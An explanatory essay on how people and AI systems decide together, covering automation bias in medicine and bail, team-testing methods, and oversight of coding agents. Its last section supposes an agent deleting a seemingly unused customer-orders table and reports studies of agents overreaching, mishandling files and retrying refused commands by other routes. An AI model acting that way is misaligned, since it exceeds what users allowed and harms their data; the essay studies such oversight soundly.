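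Decision-makers also consider how an error would affect them personally. Bail judges in Kentucky already received risk scores. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scores stayed the same, so the recommendation added no new prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright's latest estimate is that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

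Albright's explanation is that judges would share the blame with the legislature that had designed the recommendation if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) had already modelled this possibility, treating a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for anyone who departs from it. In such cases, the people who chose what to recommend at each score influence the decision separately from the score itself.

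### Who judges first

Everett and colleagues also tested whether it matters who goes first. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to read the AI's analysis before giving their own or to give their own first. Overall scores were similar, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. But clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

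The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but when clinicians went first, its input included their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Two clinicians who typed in the same patient's details could therefore get different outputs because they had also typed in different opinions. A causal diagram of such a team should have arrows in both directions between the clinician and the machine output.

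The influence of machine output may depend especially on when people see it. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated products after seeing an AI summary and other users' reviews. The summary influenced ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

### Explanations that persuade

Designers often add explanations to help people spot a machine's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). A control group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

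| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the last column shows how often radiologists chose the AI's first suggestion when it was wrong. Radiologists agreed with wrong answers most often in this format, even though lists of possible diagnoses are standard in medicine, partly because they encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

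The result for step-by-step reasoning needs some caution because GPT-4 was more accurate in that format. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% with little or no explanation and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's answer was equally good in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also excluded the cases where AI support made the most difference.

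Citations can have a similar effect. The AI in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues cited sources, and physicians judged whether each one supported its answer. The table shows how often they made the right move when they and the AI disagreed:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
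| AI wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians saw support in a citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they usually gave up a correct one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

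### Experience and workload

Experience seems to offer some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

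| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so testing them only with a reliable system would have shown little difference between them. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion.

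Workload affects how people act on a machine's output because checking it takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on the use of AI in pathology, reports that people moved, on average, 51% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's. They appeared to move further under time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify.

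Researchers know less about how people change as they get used to a system. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges appeared to use the risk scores less over the years. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether their radiologists improved with practice, because the way they randomised conditions ruled out studying trends over time.

### Which differences can be predicted

Some of this variation is between people. Yu and colleagues found that the effect of AI assistance on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. After the researchers corrected for chance variation, error fell by an average of 0.47 points among the half who benefited more and rose by an average of 0.36 points among the other half.

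Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools, alone or in combination, did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Skill did not predict it either, although it appears to if researchers measure skill and benefit on the same cases, because a radiologist who has an unlucky run without AI will probably do better next time with or without help. The apparent link disappeared when Yu and colleagues used separate cases.

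This finding may be compatible with the mammogram experiment. That experiment measured how well readers resisted wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually close to the truth. Inexperienced readers might gain more from good advice and lose more from bad, which would leave their overall benefit unremarkable.

Other traits may explain more of the difference. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement than those who did worse, though the two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI, and that financial literacy predicts how people respond to automated investment advice. Yu and colleagues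 recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on realistic cases, before deciding whether to provide it.

The same person can also respond differently at different times, sometimes predictably. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Unpredictable events can also change decisions. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

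The third kind of variation is between settings. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges who dealt with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for lenient bail, which widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with the same risk score. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers.

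Differences between settings are probably the easiest for an organisation to control, because it can change the display and measure the average result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

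However, results from written cases may not carry over to a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong answer.

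### The same error in different hands

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, each physician recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, which hospital logs usually don't show. In 23 decisions, the physician started with the correct answer and the AI gave a wrong one, with a citation that seemed to support it. In 15 of these, the physician gave up the correct answer, probably because of the AI's error. In the other eight, the physician kept the correct answer and the error did no harm. An investigator who examined only the AI would find the same kind of mistake in all 23.

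In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave on average about 60 fewer correct ratings per 100 after wrong suggestions than after correct ones, compared with about 37 fewer for very experienced radiologists. If a hospital moved such a system from its most experienced radiologists to its least experienced, each wrong suggestion would cause over 60% more wrong ratings, even though the software and its error rate stayed the same.

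A machine's causal contribution depends partly on who uses it, the form in which they see its output, and how much time they have to check it, so any figure for that contribution applies to a particular set of users and conditions. A vendor's trial with specialists may be a poor guide to how much harm the same errors would cause on a busy night shift staffed by trainees.

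## How can a team be tested when its human member is unpredictable?

A vendor can measure a model's accuracy without any users by running it on cases with known answers. The team's accuracy also depends on which recommendations people override, so improving the model can make the team less accurate.

Suppose a clinician has used a prescribing system for a year. The clinician has learned that it does badly for patients with kidney disease, ignores it for those patients and follows it for everyone else. The vendor then releases an update that is much better for kidney disease and slightly worse for other patients. Nobody tells the clinician, who carries on as before. Out of 100 patients, 20 have kidney disease:

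| Correct decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 20 patients with kidney disease | 10 | 18 |
| Model, 80 other patients | 76 | 72 |
| Model alone, all 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Clinician alone, 20 patients with kidney disease | 16 | 16 |
| Team, all 100 | 92 | 88 |

The model's accuracy rises by 4 points, but the team's falls by 4. The clinician now overrides the model on patients where the model is more accurate, and accepts eight of its errors on the other patients instead of four. Even a clinician who noticed the change and followed every new recommendation would get 90 right, fewer than with the old model.

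A designer might therefore do better by giving up some accuracy on purpose. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a user who accepts a recommendation if the model is confident enough, and otherwise does the task without help:

```
confidence needed = user's accuracy
                    − cost of doing the task / (1 + cost of an error)
```

Suppose a team earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 point for an error, and loses half a point whenever the user does the task. A user who is always right then accepts the model's answer only when the model's confidence is above 75%. Below that level, the model's accuracy makes no difference, because the user redoes the work. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of the models' own accuracy. On an artificial dataset, the expected score rose from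 0.52 to just over 0.6, while the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%.

The results on real data are weaker. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the team would actually have earned fewer points. Its expected score usually rose, but that score relies on the model's own confidence. A formula also stood in for the user, so the study shows that the most accurate model does not always make the best team, but not how often this happens.

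### What experiments on teams have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation.

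People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |

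One research group used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, two of which illustrate the last two rows. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

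The experiments may have been unusually hard on the human members. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. Among studies where the AI explained its advice, the team tended to beat the better of its two members working alone when people got feedback (g = 0.30, though this could be chance) and clearly fell short when they did not (g = −0.31).

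No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. It is also unclear which kind of experiment is more realistic, because a clinician sees far more than 30 cases but may never learn how most of them turned out.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the later ones, from 2022–23, showed no overall gain or loss. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find studies of generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 this had produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

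The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The researchers who ran the analysis checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They accepted only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models are some way behind those now in use. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

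Conversation may work better than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and the pair did better than GPT-4o alone. Chatting with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points, even though Llama was less accurate than they were.

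Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who did not. In the chat experiment, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so the ability to reply may not fully explain the difference. Both language models date from 2024, and people may not add as much to a later model if it rarely needs correcting.

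Skill at working with AI may be partly separate from skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI cannot be predicted from how well they do alone. A hospital that tests its clinicians and its software separately would therefore not know how well they work together.

### Randomising the recommendation

The most direct way to find out whether a recommendation helps is to show it in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released before trial (cash bail) or can sign a promise to return (a signature bond). An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores each person's risk of missing court or committing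 a new crime, and a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only half.

If a person released on a signature bond commits a crime, the decision was clearly an error. But nobody finds out what the people held on bail would have done if released, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises in the study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues.

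Randomisation gets around it for one comparison. Suppose, in an invented example, that each group has 1,000 cases:

| Result | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Cases were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but 30 fewer of these people got a signature bond when the judge saw the recommendation, so 30 more must have got cash bail unnecessarily. In the same group, 20 fewer people committed a crime on a signature bond, so the recommendation caused 10 more errors overall.

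Whether the recommendation made the decisions worse depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an unnecessary cash bail is less than two-thirds as bad as a missed crime, 30 unnecessary cash bails do less harm than 20 missed crimes, and the recommendation helped. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. A judge who told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous could break this assumption.

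The design cannot give an exact figure for the algorithm working alone, because a judge decided every case. When the algorithm would have chosen a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, the result of following the algorithm is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range, which is narrower when judges and the algorithm agree more often. They can do the same for any other algorithm whose decisions they can compute from the case files.

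### What happened in Dane County

The interim data covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model given the same information.

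This seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. The two studies covered different places and algorithms, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County recommendations unadjusted, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Only 5% of people in the data were later arrested for a violent crime, so for that outcome almost any increase in cash bail adds errors. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make more mistakes if someone sets its threshold for cash bail too low.

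*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Showing officials the recommendation did change their decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official saw the recommendation, compared with 58% when the official did not. But across all cases, 28% of people were accused of a new crime when the official saw the recommendation, compared with 27% when the official did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

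Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations: the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

That estimate shows a limit of the error counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if they would also have misbehaved on cash bail, so a judge could make many "correct" decisions that prevented no misbehavior. They acknowledge that their measure uses only one of the two possible outcomes, and explain that using both would require stronger assumptions.

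### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A randomised trial can show that a team falls short without showing why. People may follow the machine too often, too rarely, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems. Its method requires knowing what the person would have decided without the machine, and measures how often the person adopts the machine's answer when the two disagree.

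Suppose a clinician and a machine disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The machine is right for 80% of the 60 patients with clear scans and 20% of the 40 with blurred scans. The clinician can see which scans are blurred, and follows the machine for 70 patients, 50 with clear scans and 20 with blurred ones.

| Way of deciding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the clinician's own answer | 44 |
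| Always follow the machine | 56 |
| What the clinician actually did | 62 |
| Follow the machine 70 times, in the best cases | 74 |
| Follow the machine for every clear scan and no blurred one | 80 |

Guo and colleagues take the better of the two simple policies, 56, as the baseline and the best achievable result, 80, as the benchmark. The most that teamwork could add is therefore 24 correct decisions. They divide the shortfall as follows:

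```
reliance loss       = (80 − 74) / 24 = 25%
discrimination loss = (74 − 62) / 24 = 50%
```

The clinician loses some correct decisions by following the machine 70 times when 60 would have been best (reliance loss), and others by failing to tell good advice from bad (discrimination loss). The clinician does better than both simple policies but achieves only a quarter of the possible gain. A warning to trust the machine less would recover at most six correct decisions, while a display that drew attention to blurred scans might recover more.

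Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

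In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing over the AI alone by combining its judgments with human ones. If many of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis were like this, its average reflects researchers' choice of tasks as much as people's ability to use advice.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If a researcher treats each hotel review as unique, the "rational" person can seem to know the right answer to each one. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate in their main analysis and checked it against a more cautious one that groups similar cases. Their method also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the machine's, so it cannot represent the sepsis physicians who responded to a poor recommendation by choosing a neighbouring treatment.

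### Why a good test result may not last

Even a careful experiment's results may not hold for other people, at other times or with other versions of the software. Volunteers in a laboratory know they are being studied, and they usually work with tidier information than professionals do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that participants in laboratory studies see only details that are relevant to risk and consistent across cases. A real judge also sees how the defendant behaves and hears the lawyers. Results also depend on who takes part. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

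Field trials avoid some of these problems, but the trial itself can still affect behaviour. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's tendency to follow advice can depend on how the researchers set up the experiment, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait. A judge who sees recommendations in every second case may respond to them differently from one who sees them in every case.

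Rare failures are difficult to test. Suppose a system makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 cases. In an experiment with 300 participants and 30 cases per person, about 3% of participants, or nine people, would see one. If six of them caught the error, the true rate of catching it could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

Researchers can plant errors so that they have more of them to study, as in the trials where half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. But people who see frequent errors may become more careful. Riedl and Weidmann found that, with one-way advice, people varied nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment, so they expect scores to change with the AI's error rate. A planted-error trial can show whether clinicians are able to spot a bad recommendation, but it is a poor guide to whether they will still be checking for one after 999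 good ones.

People also change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish several effects of this, which an invented example can illustrate:

| Clinician's experience | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | 70% | 80% |
| Has used it for six months | 66% | 74% |

The tool produces an immediate gain of 10 points. Habituation then reduces this by 6, perhaps because clinicians stop checking, which leaves a lasting gain of 4. The skilling effect is a 4-point loss that appears if the hospital withdraws the tool. A short trial would detect only the initial 10-point gain.

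A longer trial that randomised cases, as in Dane County, could also mislead. The same clinicians would decide cases with and without the tool, so after six months the results would be 74% with it and roughly 66% without it, a gain of 8 points, twice the real one. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising clinicians instead. Some always have the tool, some never do, and the others start or stop using it at different times. This design needs more clinicians for the same precision, and it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout.

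However, vendors update their software, and a team needs a new test even when the new version is more accurate. As the prescribing example shows, users have built their habits around the old version's mistakes. At a minimum, a vendor could report which kinds of cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. In the example, the report would draw attention to patients without kidney disease, for whom the clinician accepts the software's recommendations without question.

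### What regulators ask for

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model in isolation, and consider human factors and whether users can interpret the output. The principles are brief, set no minimum score and do not specify whether a team should have to beat the clinician alone, the model alone or both.

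The FDA is more specific about software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It recommends studies in which a group of radiologists reads the same cases with and without the software. Such a study measures the team directly, but it mainly captures the software's immediate effect on radiologists who know they are in a study. A system would also pass if it helped radiologists but left them less accurate than the software alone, which is the pattern both meta-analyses found on average.

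Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. If the plan requires tests only of the model's accuracy, an update like the one in the prescribing example could pass.

The European Union's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. These requirements concern what people are able to do, so a maker could meet them with training and an override button, without measuring how often users catch an error.

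### Simulated users

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers of AI agents increasingly test them with language models that play the user and can repeat a test after every update. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of these simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from a standard benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

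Simulated users can make an agent look either better or worse than it is, which makes their errors hard to correct. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate at simulating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and they exposed different kinds of failure from those that real users met.

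In these studies, the user was a customer asking for something. Simulating a clinician who reviews a machine's output is probably harder, because the simulation must reproduce the clinician's mistakes. A simulator that is too cooperative might accept bad recommendations that a real clinician would question, while one that knows more medicine than the clinician might catch errors that the clinician would miss. A developer would have to test the simulator and real clinicians on the same cases, including some where the machine is wrong. If they responded similarly, the simulator could help screen later versions of the software for obvious problems, though the developer would need to check it again whenever an update changed the kinds of mistakes that clinicians see.

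## Who decides when the machine acts and the person approves?

A clinician using a prescribing system usually considers one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent works towards a person's goal in many steps, making smaller choices along the way. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a company's website load faster. The agent reads the code, concludes that the database is the problem, edits some files, runs the tests and deletes a database table that looks unused. If the table held customers' orders, an investigator has to find the choice that did the damage and then work out whose choice it was.

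Engineers can keep some control by asking the agent for a plan before it starts, or by making it request permission before certain actions, such as running a command or opening a file. Both put the person in the loop, because the agent waits for an answer, but it is less clear whether a person who approves the agent's request has decided anything.

### Counting the decisions in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an attempt by the AI company to measure who decides in this kind of work. Its researchers analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Unlike Douer and Meyer's entropy-based share, which needs only a record of outputs and actions, their method depends on what the person and the agent wrote to each other. A language model serves as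 the classifier:

1. It reads the session and lists the meaningful decisions.
2. Each decision counts as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. The classifier assigns each decision to the user or to Claude.

Every session then has two figures, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions. The website example might look like this:

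| Decision | Type | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Make the site faster | Planning | User |
| Leave the page design alone | Planning | User |
| Stop when pages load within a second | Planning | User |
| Treat the database as the problem | Planning | Agent |
| Keep to the site's existing programming language | Execution | User |
| Edit the files that query the database | Execution | Agent |
| Add an index to the database | Execution | Agent |
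| Run the tests | Execution | Agent |
| Delete the table that looks unused | Execution | Agent |

The user made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). These shares are close to the averages Anthropic found, about 70% for planning and 20% for execution.

Each message from a user set off about ten actions by Claude on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But a long run of actions doesn't necessarily mean the person has given up control. Users who seemed expert at the task set off about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices, perhaps because the experts gave more precise instructions.

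*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that points to a similar division of labour. Across 11 activities, the share of developers who gave their agents a lot of autonomy ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. However, the type of activity explained only 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. An average such as 70% may therefore describe any particular engineer poorly.

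### What the count leaves out

It is hard to tell how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed code. But the records can't show whose idea a change was. The company also reports that its classifiers' labels matched a strong reference model's on most sessions, though two language models could easily make the same mistakes. It considers many sessions too long and complex to treat human labels as the correct answer.

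Silent acceptance is particularly hard to classify. In the website example, the agent treats the database as the problem and the engineer doesn't object. The engineer may have agreed, trusted the agent, or skipped that part of the output. The transcript is the same in each case, but the classifier has to assign the decision to one party.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), the two researchers who coded interviews with 22 people who had talked to a chatbot could attribute an intention or an action to the person, the AI or a "hybrid" of the two. If someone went to a bookshop because the chatbot had suggested it, the researchers credited the person with carrying out the action and also coded it as hybrid.

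A hybrid category would turn Anthropic's percentages into ranges. If the engineer silently accepted everything the agent did, the engineer's share could be anywhere from 75% to 100% of planning decisions and from 20% to 100% of execution decisions, depending on how we treat silence. That choice matters much more for execution decisions, which include the agent's deletion of the table.

The percentages also depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. If it counted edits to ten files as ten decisions instead of one, the engineer's share of execution decisions would fall from 20% to 7%, even though nobody had acted differently.

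A more serious limitation for an investigator is that every decision counts equally, so deleting the table counts as much as running the tests. The label "execution" may even make a decision sound like a minor detail, when one execution decision caused all of the harm. The 70% and 20% figures describe how people and agents usually divide the work, but they are little help in identifying who made the decision that led to a particular accident.

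People also make decisions outside the session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits (saved sets of changes to a project). The person or the agent had discarded or rewritten the rest. Anthropic's researchers could not see what happened to the code after a session ended, so their count would miss an engineer who discarded the agent's work the next morning.

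### Is approval a decision?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its requests for permission.

This gap could exist even if people read permission requests as carefully as they read plans. Most requests probably concern routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with. Refusing a command may not achieve much if the agent then tries another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

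To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that they were being assessed but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

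| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

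Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since the same article announced that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than engineers working on their own would have. To judge the comparison, readers also need to know how often the automated check blocks harmless commands, because a check that blocked every command would block every dangerous one. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

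An independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply the following results for those seven actions:

| Who decided on permission | Overreaching actions blocked |
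|---|---|
| The person, one action at a time | About 60% |
| An automated reviewer | About 54% |
| The person, through standing rules written in advance | About 40% |

The people who approved actions one at a time did at least as well as the automated reviewer. But more than a third of the actions in this experiment were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, and the day was too short for them to tire much. Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a whole session, which is probably closer to ordinary work.

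The people who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreaching actions back to them for approval. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, so a log would show human consent for 90% of them.

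Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to take more care when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved without a close look more often than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), perhaps because they used agents in riskier ways. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what developers in general do.

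Even an attentive person may learn little from a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

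The reason to refuse a request may also lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues about tasks with several steps. An engineer might reasonably let an agent read a list of customers, and an hour later let it send a file to a supplier, without realising that the file contains the list.

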